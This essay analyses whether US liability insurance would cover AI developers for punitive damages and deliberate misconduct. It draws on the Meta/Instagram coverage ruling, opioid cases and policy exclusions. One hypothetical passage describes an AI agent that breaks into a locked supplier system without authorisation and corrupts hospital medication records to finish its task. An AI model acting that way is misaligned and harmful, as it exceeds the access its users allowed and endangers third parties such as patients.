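# Insurability of punitive damages and deliberate misconduct in AI liability

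## Liability insurance, punitive damages and degrees of fault

Liability insurance pays the damages that a company owes to people it has harmed, and insurers sell it as protection against accidents. In the United States, the law and the policies themselves restrict or forbid payment when the company intended the harm, knew it was coming, or owes the money as a punishment. Courts developed most of these restrictions in cases about cars, fires and defective products. The restrictions now matter to AI developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI because these companies make deliberate, well-documented choices about how much testing to do and which safeguards to keep.

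Suppose a developer relaxes one safeguard on a model, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with breaking into computers. A user gets that help and shuts down a hospital's network, patients die, and their families sue the developer. The developer's lawyer has to work out whether the insurers will pay, whether the company will have to pay from its own money, and whether some damages will go unpaid once both sources run out. The answer depends largely on how the company's insurance policies define an accident, and even more on what its people knew when they relaxed the filter.

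### How a liability policy pays

A liability policy is a contract in which a company pays a premium and the insurer takes on two duties. The duty to defend requires the insurer to pay for the company's lawyers when someone sues the company. The duty to indemnify requires the insurer to pay the settlement or judgment, up to a maximum called the policy limit.

An insurer can have a duty to defend a lawsuit even if it doesn't have to pay the judgment. According to Chambers and Partners' *Insurance Litigation 2025* (2025), a guide to US practice, courts treat the duty to defend as broader than the duty to indemnify. They decide it by comparing the lawsuit's allegations with the policy's terms, though some states now make the insurer also consider facts it knows from other sources. The duty to indemnify depends on the actual facts, which usually aren't settled until the lawsuit ends. So an insurer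 may pay for years to defend a developer against claims of both carelessness and deliberate harm, then refuse to pay the judgment because the jury found the harm deliberate.

Large companies usually buy liability insurance in layers from several insurers. Suppose a developer bears the first $1 million of any loss, a primary insurer covers the next $10 million, a second insurer the $40 million above that, and a third the $50 million on top. A $70 million judgment would cost the developer $1 million and the three insurers $10 million, $40 million and $19 million. A $400 million judgment would exhaust all three layers and leave the developer owing $300 million. Each insurer can also take its own view of whether its policy covers the claim, so the primary insurer may pay while one higher up refuses.

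A policyholder can be personally liable for the part of a judgment that exceeds the policy limit. The dispute that led to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003) began when Curtis Campbell caused a collision in Utah that killed one driver and permanently disabled another. His policy limit was $50,000. His insurer, State Farm, rejected offers to settle for that amount, assured him that his assets were safe, and went to trial. The jury returned a verdict of $185,849. State Farm at first refused to cover the $135,849 above the limit, and its lawyer suggested that the Campbells put their property up for sale. State Farm later paid the whole judgment, but its conduct had already given the Campbells grounds for a much larger lawsuit against it.

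Insurers can set a premium only if chance plays a large part in the loss. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six conditions that a risk should meet before private insurers can carry it, including randomness, a limit on the worst loss, and the absence of intentional acts and moral hazard (the tendency of insured people to take less care). Losses that a company could choose to cause and then claim from its insurer would fail the conditions on randomness and intent. The risk of a catastrophe caused by a widely used AI model might fail the condition on the worst loss, even if nobody did anything wrong.

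### The policies an AI developer buys

Four kinds of policy matter most. General liability insurance covers bodily injury and property damage, so the hospital patients' families would hope to be compensated from it. It usually pays only for an "occurrence", which the standard wording defines as an accident. Technology errors and omissions insurance (tech E&O) covers customers' financial losses when a product or service fails, and often excludes bodily injury. Cyber insurance covers the costs of intrusions and data breaches, including some claims by people whose data leaked. Directors' and officers' insurance (D&O) covers the people who run the company, and in some suits the company itself, against claims such as a shareholder's complaint that they hid a known danger.

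Insurers wrote most of these policies without AI in mind. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions, and found that cyber, tech E&O and D&O policies often neither expressly cover nor exclude a loss in which AI played a part. The study relies on insurers' public statements, mostly about businesses that use AI, so it is a weak guide to what a developer's negotiated policy would pay. General liability policies have moved further toward exclusion. Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms, has published endorsements that remove cover for harm arising from generative AI. In November, Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that AI exclusions were spreading through general liability and E&O policies. A developer whose policy has such an exclusion could lose cover for the hospital deaths regardless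 of what it knew.

The sums insured are also small relative to the possible losses. Insurance Journal (2025), relaying a Financial Times story, reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Another person familiar with the matter put the figure much lower, and all the sources agreed that it fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims then pending. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reported from the company's October 2026 filing that its insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic also warned in the filing that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity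 or the expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

### The ladder of fault

Courts grade wrongdoing by what the wrongdoer knew and wanted. The table applies five grades to a developer and its hacking filter.

| Rung | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Failing to take the care that a reasonable company would take | An engineer retunes the filter and overlooks a test result showing that it now lets some attacks through |
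| Gross negligence | An extreme departure from ordinary care | The company retunes the filter and releases the model without running any of its usual tests |
| Conscious disregard | Knowing of a serious risk to others and going ahead anyway, without wanting the harm | An executive reads a warning that the filter now passes working attack code, hopes that nobody will exploit it, and approves the release |
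| Substantial certainty | Knowing that harm is practically sure to follow | Logs show a customer preparing to shut down a hospital's network with the model's help, and executives knowingly leave his access open to keep the account |
| Intent | Wanting the harm | An executive orders the company's own AI agent to wreck a rival's servers |

The meanings of these terms vary more than the table suggests. In Texas, for instance, "gross negligence" requires actual awareness of an extreme risk, which the table classes as conscious disregard. Courts also often treat substantial certainty of harm as a form of intent. This matters a great deal for insurance because a developer may know that harm is nearly certain while wishing it would not happen.

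The families can recover compensatory damages, which make good their loss, at every degree of fault, provided they prove the rest of their case, such as that the relaxed filter contributed to the deaths. Under some product-liability rules, they would not need to prove fault at all. Punitive damages are added to compensation to punish the defendant and deter others, and in most states they become available only from around the middle of the scale of fault.

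Proving the degree of fault means proving what people inside the company knew, and AI developers keep an unusual record of this in their safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and which safeguards each capability requires. The developer writes these rules and can revise them, so successive versions form a dated record of which risks it took seriously and when it relaxed its precautions. A developer that followed a sensible framework has evidence of care, while one that dropped a safeguard its own framework had called necessary will struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseen.

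### When a court can award punitive damages

Several of the leading developers have their headquarters in California, where *Civil Code section 3294* requires a plaintiff seeking punitive damages to prove that the defendant was guilty of "oppression, fraud, or malice". The section excludes claims for breach of contract, so a customer who complains only of a broken service agreement cannot get punitive damages. Relatives who sue in California over a death for their own losses generally cannot get them either, unless a court has convicted the defendant of a felony for the killing. The patients' families would instead have to seek punitive damages on behalf of the patients' estates in a survival action, which continues the claim that each patient had before dying.

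Malice is either conduct by which the defendant intends to injure the plaintiff or "despicable conduct" that the defendant carries on "with a willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others". The second form is the main concern for a developer because it requires no wish to hurt anyone. It still requires more than awareness of a risk, since the jury must also find the conduct despicable. A developer that replaced the old filter with another precaution, even an inadequate one, would argue that decent people could make the same misjudgment.

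Oppression also requires despicable conduct, which must subject someone to cruel and unjust hardship in knowing disregard of that person's rights. Fraud covers lies and the concealment of important facts, if the defendant intended to deprive someone of property or legal rights or cause some other injury. A developer that told hospitals the old filter was still running might face a fraud claim as well as one for malice. If the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must also have had the guilty knowledge or given the approval.

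The families would have to prove all this by clear and convincing evidence. This standard is higher than the one for compensation, which requires only that a fact be more likely true than not, but lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A juror who thinks it slightly more likely than not that the executive read the warning should therefore refuse punitive damages but still award compensation for the careless release. Jurors may hear evidence of the defendant's finances only after they have awarded actual damages and found malice, oppression or fraud, under a rule quoted in Justia's *California Civil Jury Instructions (CACI)* (2017).

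Other states set different standards. Finsness's *Punitive damages*, an overview written around 2020 for the insurer Markel, places Maryland among the strictest because its courts require an intent to injure, fraud or an evil motive. The executive who read the warning and hoped for the best would probably escape punitive damages there. A few states, including Michigan, Nebraska and Washington, generally do not allow them.

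### How large the punishment can be

The main constitutional limit on punitive damages comes from the Campbells' second lawsuit, in which they sued State Farm for bad faith and fraud over its handling of the crash claims. A jury awarded them $2.6 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $1 million and $25 million. Utah's highest court restored the $145 million, but the U.S. Supreme Court overturned it as a violation of due process, the constitutional guarantee against arbitrary punishment.

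The Court told judges to weigh three things: how reprehensible the conduct was, how the punitive award compares with the actual or potential harm, and how it compares with the civil penalties for similar conduct. Reprehensibility counts most, and conduct is more reprehensible when it causes physical harm, shows reckless disregard for health or safety, is repeated, or involves malice or deceit. The Court declined to set a formula for comparing the award with the harm, but wrote that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would survive. Where the compensation is substantial, a much lower ratio may be the most that the Constitution allows, and the Court thought that the Campbells' $1 million in compensation probably justified a punitive award of about the same size.

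Lower courts have kept some discretion over the ratio of punitive damages to compensation. Finsness recounts a case over the weedkiller Roundup in which a federal judge cut a $75 million punitive award against Monsanto to $20 million, about four times the compensation. The ratio for an AI catastrophe would probably be closer to one-to-one because the compensation would be so large. If a court awarded $2 billion in compensation, punitive damages might add roughly another $2 billion, and a sum several times higher would risk reversal on appeal. The victims might also sue separately and in different states. No state may punish a developer for harm to people who are not before its courts, but each group of plaintiffs can seek a punitive award for its own injuries.

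Many states also set their own caps on punitive damages, and some of these caps rise with the degree of fault. According to Finsness, Florida limits punitive damages to the greater of three times compensatory damages or $500,000, raises the cap when the defendant acted for financial gain, and removes it when the defendant intended harm.

Neither the caps nor the constitutional ratio applies to compensation, and angry juries seem to know this. Finsness cites a 2018 Texas trucking case in which the jury awarded $89 million in compensation and no punitive damages. Some observers suspected that the jurors were avoiding the state's cap, although nobody can tell from the verdict. An insured defendant may even welcome such a verdict, since compensation is the part of a judgment that insurers are most likely to pay.

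### The order in which a claim meets the limits

When the developer submits the families' lawsuit to its insurers, the obstacles to payment arise in a fairly settled order. A general liability insurer first asks whether there was an accident, and the developer must show that the deaths meet the policy's definition of an occurrence. Tech E&O, cyber and D&O policies mostly don't require an occurrence, so disputes under them tend to begin with the exclusions, which remove cover for such things as intended harm, fraud, crime and knowing violations of law. The insurer must usually prove that an exclusion applies.

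Even when a policy's wording covers a claim, state law can prevent the insurer from paying it. A public-policy bar forbids insurers to pay for certain willful wrongs. Like the accident requirement and the exclusions, it can remove cover for the entire judgment, including the families' compensation. The state's rule on insuring punitive damages applies last and affects only the punitive part. According to Chambers and Partners, some states will not enforce a policy term covering punitive damages. In one of those states, the developer whose executive read the warning and approved the release might have its insurers compensate the families, up to the policy limits, but still have to pay the punitive award itself.

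## Whether a deliberate design decision can count as an accident

The patients' families will look first to the developer's general liability policy, which covers only accidents. The insurer will argue that the developer relaxed the safety filter deliberately, and the developer will reply that nobody wanted the patients to die. Both are right, so coverage depends on whether the legal test for an accident applies to the act or to the harm.

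Courts have read "accident" to require an unintended act in some cases and only unintended harm in others. Suppose a landowner hires a crew to cut down some trees, wrongly believing that they stand on her side of the boundary. The neighbor's loss isn't an accident under the first reading, because the landowner meant the crew to cut those trees, but it is under the second, because she never meant to damage anyone else's property. Both readings would cover her if a worker dropped a chainsaw on the neighbor's greenhouse, and neither would if she had ordered the felling out of spite. They differ on deliberate acts with unwanted results, which include many of the business decisions that lead to lawsuits.

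California courts mostly ask whether the insured's act was deliberate, with an exception where some further, unforeseen event produced the damage. A landowner lost under this rule in 2022, in *Ghukasian v. Aegis Security Insurance Co.* In February 2026 a Delaware judge applied the rule to the design of Facebook and Instagram, and his decision is probably the best available guide to how an AI developer would fare.

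### The ruling against Meta

The Delaware Superior Court's *Hartford Casualty Insurance Co. v. Instagram, LLC* (2026) grew out of several thousand lawsuits over the harm that Meta's platforms allegedly do to children. About 3,400 complaints concern individual children and describe addiction, depression and self-harm. School districts and local governments filed about 1,700 more, and 43 states have also sued. These public bodies want to recover what they spent on the youth mental health crisis. The plaintiffs all allege that Meta designed its platforms to hold users' attention by exploiting psychological weaknesses, and aimed those designs at minors.

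Meta asked its general liability insurers to pay for its defense. They refused to defend most of the claims but agreed to defend some of the individual ones under a reservation of rights, meaning the insurer pays for now but keeps the right to deny cover later. Hartford then sued in Delaware, Meta's state of incorporation. Hartford and Chubb asked Judge Sheldon Rennie to declare that they owed Meta no defense. Both sides agreed that California law governed the meaning of "accident".

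The insurers won even though California sets a high bar for avoiding the duty to defend. An insurer must show that the claim cannot fall within the policy on any conceivable theory, and it fails if a relevant fact remains in dispute.

Judge Rennie reasoned that the insurers would have to defend Meta if the plaintiffs alleged either conduct that was not strictly deliberate or an additional, unexpected and independent event that might have produced the harm. He found that the plaintiffs had alleged neither.

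On the first question, Meta mainly argued that many plaintiffs had sued it for negligence, which insurance against accidents is supposed to cover, and claimed that it "should have known" its designs were dangerous. The judge looked at the alleged conduct rather than the negligence label. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta chose its features to increase engagement, and building a recommendation algorithm is a deliberate act. "Should have known" referred to a risk that Meta ought to have foreseen when it made those choices, not to a mistake in building the features. To be entitled to a defense, Meta needed allegations of a real slip, comparable to a misprint in an advertisement or a worker losing his grip on a chainsaw, and it pointed to none.

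Meta also argued that it never intended to hurt anyone. Judge Rennie held that this was irrelevant because "accident" in California refers to the insured's act, not the result the insured intended. Some older California decisions had found an accident when the act was deliberate but the harm was unintended. In his view, those decisions stopped being good law in 2009, when the state's supreme court decided *Delgado v. Interinsurance Exchange*, a case about an assault. He acknowledged in a footnote that courts say subjective intent doesn't matter, yet examine the purpose of a company's conduct to decide whether it was deliberate. He reconciled the two by treating purpose as the company's undeniable, high-level motive, such as selling guns or cutting trees.

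The judge did not treat Meta's alleged failure to warn parents as an accident either. California courts do not treat misrepresentations as accidents, even negligent ones, and he thought the failure-to-warn claims were essentially misrepresentation claims. But he noted that Meta had not argued them separately from the design claims, and that a failure to warn might in principle be a separate basis for negligence, so another company could still try that argument.

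Foreseeability also mattered to the second question. Meta argued that it had not anticipated eating disorders or suicides, and that harmful posts by users were the independent acts of third parties. The judge concluded that the injuries were within the foreseeable range of outcomes from a design meant to increase children's engagement. He relied partly on *Navigators Specialty Insurance Co. v. Moorefield Construction*, a California case holding that damage to a floor was not an accident when a contractor had laid carpet tiles despite a moisture risk that it knew about but underestimated. The arrival of harmful posts was also part of the design, since Meta had allegedly built its platforms to collect and deliver what users posted.

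### What the ruling leaves open

Judge Rennie decided only whether the insurers had to pay for Meta's lawyers. He compared the plaintiffs' allegations with the policies and made no finding about what Meta intended. He left open the duty to indemnify, which could require discovery into the facts (Insurance Journal, *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation*, 2026). That is of limited help to Meta, because a company that cannot show even a possibility of cover will usually struggle to collect for a judgment in the same case. Meta would need the evidence at trial to reveal an inadvertent act that the plaintiffs had not alleged.

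The Delaware Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendants Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram LLC's Motion for Reargument* (2026), issued on May 13, denied Meta's request to reconsider the ruling. Meta had argued, among other things, that a jury's negligence verdict against it in March proved that its conduct could be accidental. The judge replied that a company can be liable for negligence without triggering a policy that covers accidents. He also refused to consider testimony from the trial, because an insurer judges its duty to defend on what it knows when the policyholder first asks for a defense. Under this approach, a developer should give its insurer any evidence of an honest mistake when it first asks for a defense, because evidence that emerges later at trial won't help it secure one.

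The same order entered a partial final judgment, which allowed an immediate appeal, but left for later Chubb's demand that Meta repay the defense costs Chubb had already advanced. Meta appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court on June 11, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026), and the appeal appears to be still pending in early December 2026. Google faces similar suits over YouTube. Law360's *Google's Calif. Forum Win Sets Stage For MDL Coverage Fight* reported on October 1 that Google had won its request to have a California state court hear its coverage dispute. California judges may therefore decide whether Judge Rennie read California law correctly.

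### The opioid cases behind it

Judge Rennie took his two questions from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *AIU Insurance Company v. McKesson Corporation* (2024). McKesson distributes drugs to pharmacies and had been sued by plaintiffs who blamed it for part of the opioid epidemic. It told the court that it had merely shipped medicines to customers and might have inadvertently failed to train its staff to spot suspicious orders. The judges found no such allegation in the complaints, which alleged that McKesson had intentionally flooded the market and ignored its safeguards, conduct that is unlikely to be accidental.

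McKesson then pointed to the doctors who wrote the prescriptions, the pharmacists who filled them, and the fact that some patients moved on to heroin. The judges thought it "simply not credible" that the resulting addictions and deaths happened by chance. According to the plaintiffs, these harms were almost inevitable once the company had oversupplied the drugs on such a scale.

The judges based this on *Travelers Property Casualty Co. of America v. Actavis* (2017), in which a California appeals court held that an insurer did not have to defend Watson, an opioid manufacturer, against claims that it used a deceptive marketing scheme to increase sales. The court concluded that the injuries resulted directly from the flood of opioids that the scheme produced, not indirectly from negligence or from chance events outside Watson's control. It also held that a doctor's decision to prescribe, or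 misprescribe, an opioid was neither independent nor unforeseen.

*Actavis*, a published decision of a California court, carries more legal weight than *McKesson*, the case that made it famous. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit marked *McKesson* as unpublished, so it does not bind later courts. California's highest court agreed to review *Actavis*, waited until it had decided a related case, and then dismissed the review, which left *Actavis* standing. The Ninth Circuit judges took the dismissal as a sign that *Actavis* remained good law. They may be right, but a dismissal is much weaker evidence of that than an opinion endorsing the reasoning.

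### The case that points the other way

The best authority for an AI developer is a related case, the Supreme Court of California's *Liberty Surplus Insurance Corporation v. Ledesma & Meyer Construction Company* (2018). Ledesma & Meyer, which was managing a construction project at a middle school, hired Darold Hecht as an assistant superintendent and assigned him to the site. A 13-year-old student later sued, alleging that Hecht had sexually abused her and that the company had been negligent in hiring, supervising and keeping him. The insurer argued that hiring someone is a deliberate act and that the hiring was too remote from the abuse.

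The court rejected both arguments. Hecht's abuse was plainly willful, but the court considered it from the company's point of view, because the company was seeking cover. For the company, the abuse could be an "unexpected, independent, and unforeseen happening" that followed a deliberate decision to employ him. The court also held that if the hiring was close enough to the abuse to make the company liable, it was not too remote for insurance purposes. It added that "accident" is a broader term that includes negligence, so an insurer that covers accidents promises to cover negligent acts.

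Policyholders' lawyers welcomed the decision. The law firm Payne & Fears's *California Supreme Court Rights the "Occurrence" Ship* (2018) presented it as a rule that unintended harm from intentional conduct triggers cover. Later judges have read it more narrowly. The Ninth Circuit confined it to negligent hiring, retention and supervision, which the question before the California Supreme Court concerned. Judge Rennie distinguished it on the facts, because Meta's platforms existed to deliver users' posts, whereas the superintendent was not employed to abuse children.

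His distinction is the more persuasive of the two. The Supreme Court of California answered a question about employers, but it reasoned from general principles about accidents and causes that don't depend on an employment contract. The cases are better distinguished by how closely the third party's conduct matched what the company was trying to bring about.

### States that ask about the harm

In other states, including Kentucky and South Carolina, a deliberate act can be an accident as long as the injury is unintentional. The judges in *McKesson* acknowledged that insurers had lost opioid cases under the law of those two states.

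Hawaii's highest court went further in *Aloha Petroleum v. National Union Fire Insurance Co.* (2024), holding that reckless conduct can be an accident. Honolulu and Maui had sued Aloha, a fuel seller, and other oil companies, alleging that they knew their products would damage the climate and misled the public about it. Aloha's insurers argued that a company that knows of a danger and carries on cannot call the result an accident. Under the court's ruling, a company that knowingly takes a risk of harm can still call the result an accident, unless it intended the harm or expected it with practical certainty. The court also held that greenhouse gases are pollutants under a standard pollution exclusion, so Aloha's coverage depended on that part of its policies too.

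Hawaii's rule draws the line between conscious disregard and substantial certainty, so harm caused by a company that knowingly risked other people's safety could still count as an accident. California's test doesn't depend on the degree of fault. The landowner who misjudged her boundary had only made a mistake, but she lost her cover because the felling was deliberate.

A recent New York case suggests that California is not alone in its strictness. In *Granite Ins. v. KM Tactical*, Judge Carter (2026) held that none of three suits against a seller of kits for "ghost guns", firearms without serial numbers, alleged an accident. Buffalo, Rochester and the State of New York had accused the seller of deliberately shipping the kits to New York in violation of the law. The judge ruled that the insurers owed neither a defense nor indemnity, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Rules For Insurers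 In Ghost Guns Coverage Dispute* (2026). Deliberately breaking the law is a good deal worse than choosing a risky design, so the case only modestly supports treating an AI developer the same way.

### The policyholders' complaint and the insurers' answer

Lawyers for policyholders think the California decisions no longer give the accident requirement its ordinary meaning. United Policyholders, an advocacy group, asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider *McKesson*, arguing that every other US court to consider the question for opioid distributors had ruled differently (described in Mealey's *Amicus Curiae Argues In Support Of Drug Distributor In Opioid Coverage Dispute* (2024)). That claim covers only distributors; *Actavis*, which involved a manufacturer, had already been decided for the insurers. In Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Wins in Opioid Cases Loom Over Gun, Climate Liability*, Cléa Liquard,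 a partner at Covington & Burling, called a similar ruling about a gun accessory maker "misguided and very cramped". Her firm represents policyholders, including Meta in the Delaware case.

Law360's *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend* raises a related worry in its title. Companies buy liability insurance partly so that the insurer will pay their lawyers while the facts are in doubt. If a judge can disregard the word "negligence" in a complaint at the outset and find that it alleges only deliberate choices, the company must pay for its own defense and may never recover the cost, even if it wins at trial.

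The insurers make a good point that if the word "negligently" were enough, any plaintiff's lawyer could create insurance cover by adding it to a complaint, and the accident requirement would have no effect. They also say that an insurer with no possible liability is entitled to leave early. Judge Rennie agreed, since a delay would have forced the insurers to fund a defense they did not owe.

The insurers have a weaker answer to a deeper problem, which is how their reading leaves room for negligence. Negligence normally requires harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen, and most corporate negligence involves some deliberate decision, such as how many inspectors to hire or which part to buy. If a deliberate act followed by foreseeable harm can never be an accident, then a policy against accidents covers little of the negligence that companies commit. That is difficult to square with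 the finding of California's highest court that such policies promise to cover negligent acts. The insurers can reply that slips and misprints remain covered, and that some harms are foreseeable in a general way without being the natural result of the company's plan. The second point is sensible, but it requires courts to ask how likely the harm was, and Judge Rennie gave little guidance on that.

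### Releasing a model with fewer safeguards

Developers based in California are likely to face that state's rule even if they litigate elsewhere. The parties in Meta's case, for example, agreed on California law in a Delaware court. But a policy can name another state's law, and a developer with good brokers might try to negotiate for one under which coverage depends on whether the harm was accidental.

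Under the California rule, releasing the model with a weaker filter is almost certainly a deliberate act. If the families allege that the developer relaxed the filter because customers were complaining about refused requests, they are describing a voluntary decision with a commercial purpose, much like Meta's pursuit of engagement. The developer's sincere belief that the remaining safeguards were good enough would not help it at this step, just as the landowner's belief about her boundary did not help her.

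If an engineer loaded the wrong configuration file and unknowingly switched the filter off, that would be an accident, like the dropped chainsaw. The engineer who retuned the filter and overlooked a bad test result is a harder case. An insurer would say that he meant to retune the filter and the company meant to release the model, so the overlooked result was only a mistake about the facts. The developer would say that overlooking a document is as inadvertent as a misprint. The insurer should probably have to defend the developer if the families allege the oversight, given how much the insurer has to disprove. McKesson's similar argument failed because the plaintiffs in its case had not alleged such an oversight.

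Much therefore depends on how the families' lawyers write the complaint. They can allege an oversight to reach the insurer's money and, if they also want punitive damages, allege that executives knew the danger. In California, an insurer that must defend one claim must generally defend the whole lawsuit, so a few well-founded paragraphs about a missed test result could oblige it to pay for defending the other claims too.

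Plaintiffs don't always have that freedom. Recamara (2026), in *Meta's insurers already won't defend it*, explains that suits over social media focus on design partly because Section 230, a federal statute, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A claim about design can avoid that protection, but it also describes a deliberate choice. Thirty states took this approach in a trial against Meta that began in August 2026, seeking more than $1 trillion. Families suing an AI developer would also tend to challenge the design, because the model itself wrote the attack code.

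### A malicious user as the unforeseen event

If the release was deliberate, the developer must point to an unforeseen event between the release and the deaths, and the obvious candidate is the attack. The developer can cite *Ledesma* and argue that it chose to release a model just as the construction company chose to hire a superintendent, and that a criminal then did something it neither wanted nor expected.

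The insurer's closest precedent is *James River Insurance Co. v. SureFire*, which concerned a 2022 school shooting in Washington, DC. Simpson Thacher's *California Court Rules That Liability Insurer Has No Duty To Defend* (2025) reports that a federal court in California found no occurrence and no duty to defend SureFire, which made gun accessories used in the shooting. The plaintiffs had alleged that SureFire's marketing influenced the gunman and that the shooting depended on it, so the court did not accept his crime as an unforeseen event. SureFire has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gun Company Appeals Ruling for Insurer in School Shooting Case*.

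To win any damages, the families must show that the relaxed filter contributed to the attack. An insurer could then cite *SureFire* to argue that the attack depended on the developer's own choice and so was not an accident. But the student who sued Ledesma & Meyer also had to show that the hiring contributed to the abuse, and the court still found that the abuse could be an accident. A causal link therefore cannot be enough to defeat cover.

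A better test is how far the developer could foresee the attack, which places it somewhere between the construction company and Meta. It did not build the model to help people shut down hospitals, and its terms of use presumably forbid that. Nor is a single attack a near-inevitable result of releasing a model, unlike addiction when towns are flooded with opioids. But if the developer's safety framework named cyberattacks as a danger the filter was there to prevent, the developer looks rather like the contractor who knew about the moisture and laid the carpet tiles anyway. A specific internal warning would weaken the argument that the attack was an accident, and records of earlier attacks through the same gap would probably defeat it.

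The developer would have a much better chance of cover under *Ledesma* if it had never considered that kind of misuse, or if the attacker had bypassed the remaining safeguards with a technique nobody expected.

### An unplanned act by the model

Now suppose no human attacker is involved. A customer asks the developer's AI agent to collect delivery records from a supplier. The agent finds the supplier's system locked. Although neither the customer nor the developer asked for a break-in, it breaks in through a flaw in a shared network and corrupts the hospital's medication records on the way.

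No court appears to have decided whether an act like this can be the independent event that restores cover. The insurer would argue that the agent is a product the developer made and trained, and that its behavior follows from the decision to release it. The developer could reply that the independent act in *Ledesma* did not have to be an outsider's, since Hecht worked for the company under its supervision. It could also compare the agent to a defective product. Meta cited *Geddes & Smith v. St. Paul-Mercury Indemnity Co.* (1959), in which California's highest court treated a product defect as unforeseen even though the company had distributed the product deliberately. Judge Rennie did not discuss that case in his analysis, and his view that unintended harm alone cannot make an event an accident leaves it unclear how widely the case applies.

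The comparison with a defective product seems the stronger argument. Every manufacturer sells its goods deliberately, and few would buy general liability insurance if that alone meant a product's failure couldn't count as an accident. But the comparison works only if the failure was unexpected. Suppose the developer's testers had watched the agent break into locked systems to finish its tasks, and the company released it with a note about the behavior. The insurer would again point to the contractor and the damp floor. Testing can therefore produce the evidence that defeats a claim, although a developer that tested and then fixed the problem would be in a far better position than one that did neither.

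Most of these distinctions matter little in states where courts look at the harm to decide what counts as an accident. Harm from the overlooked test result, the surprising attacker or the runaway agent would be accidental. Under Hawaii's rule, so would harm from the release that an executive approved after reading a warning, hoping that no harm would follow. The result would be different for executives who left access open to the customer whose logs show him preparing to shut down a hospital, because they would know that the harm was practically certain. Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* (2026) calls the Meta decision "only an early skirmish", and the California courts or the Delaware Supreme Court could still narrow it. Even if they did, a developer that established an accident would have to get past the policy's exclusions, starting with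 the one for harm that it expected or intended.

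## Policy exclusions for intended harm, dishonesty and known violations

Even if the developer establishes that the hospital deaths were an accident, its general liability insurer can refuse to pay by proving that the developer expected them. DAN RRG (2026), which insures diving businesses, uses the common wording of this exclusion in a form dated May 1. The wording removes cover for injury or damage "expected or intended from the standpoint of the Insured". The only exception is for reasonable force used to protect people or property, which will rarely help a software company.

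Most of the difficulty in applying exclusions for "expected or intended" harm comes from the word "expected", because courts disagree about whose foresight counts and how likely the harm had to be.

### What a company expects

Under a subjective test, the insurer must prove that the company actually foresaw the harm, while an objective test requires proof only that a reasonable company with the same information would have foreseen it. Suppose a researcher emails an executive to warn that the relaxed filter now lets working attack code through, and the executive approves the release without opening the email. The executive did not foresee the harm, but a reasonable executive would have read the warning before approving the release and so would have foreseen it.

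The words "from the standpoint of the Insured" support the subjective test, and many courts apply it. An objective test would also bring the exclusion close to ordinary negligence, which companies buy the insurance to cover. Insurers reply that companies rarely admit to expecting harm, and that a subjective test rewards executives for not opening emails. They have a point, but a court can infer what a company knew from its test logs, meeting minutes and earlier incidents.

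The label "subjective" isn't always reliable. Haynes Boone's *Insurance Recovery 2025 Year in Review* (2026), a law firm's digest of court rulings, describes a Michigan homeowner who shot at an occupied vehicle in his driveway and killed a woman. He said he meant to fire but not to hurt her. A federal appeals court ruled for his insurer under a standard that the digest calls subjective, although the standard depended on what he *should* reasonably have expected.

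Courts also differ on how likely the harm must be. In *United States Fire Insurance Co. v. Peterson's Oil Service* (2025), customers alleged that a heating-oil company had added biodiesel to their oil despite signs that it could damage their equipment. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit held that even reckless conduct can be an accident, according to Haynes Boone. To lose cover because the harm wasn't accidental, the company "must have intended or been substantially certain of the type of harm inflicted". In *Granite State Insurance Co. v. Primary Arms* (2025), a dispute over sales of parts for untraceable guns, a federal appeals court applied a test that makes cover much easier to lose. It held that injuries aren't accidental if they ordinarily follow from a deliberate act or if the seller could reasonably have anticipated them. These cases concerned the meaning of "accident",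 not the exclusion, but a court deciding what a company expected would consider much the same evidence and might well adopt one of these standards.

Suppose the developer's risk team had estimated a 5% chance of a deadly attack through the relaxed filter within a year. The developer did not expect the deaths under the First Circuit's standard, but it might lose coverage under the *Primary Arms* standard because its own staff had anticipated them. An estimate of 60% would strengthen the insurer's case but would still fall well short of substantial certainty, the only level at which the two tests agree.

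The developer could also rely on the First Circuit's reference to the "type" of harm. It may have been sure that the relaxed filter would lead to stolen passwords but not imagined that a hospital would lose its systems. The insurer would answer that both are computer intrusions, so the result would depend on how broadly the court described the harm.

The exclusion for intended harm is harder to apply when a product has many users. A developer with 100 million users that estimates a one-in-a-million chance of fatal misuse per user should expect about 100 deaths, and an insurer could argue that the developer was therefore certain of harm. But carmakers also know that some of their customers will die in crashes each year, and they still buy liability insurance. The exclusion makes more sense if it requires knowledge of a particular danger, such as an identified attacker or a defect that is already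 hurting people.

### Fraud, crime and deliberate lawbreaking

The hospital will probably sue too, for the cost of restoring its data and for lost revenue. The developer would seek coverage under its tech E&O or cyber policy. The conduct exclusions in these policies concern dishonesty and lawbreaking more than expected harm. Beazley, a specialist insurer, excludes losses from criminal, dishonest, fraudulent or malicious acts and from any "intentional or knowing violation of the law" in the 2019 edition of its form for media and technology companies.

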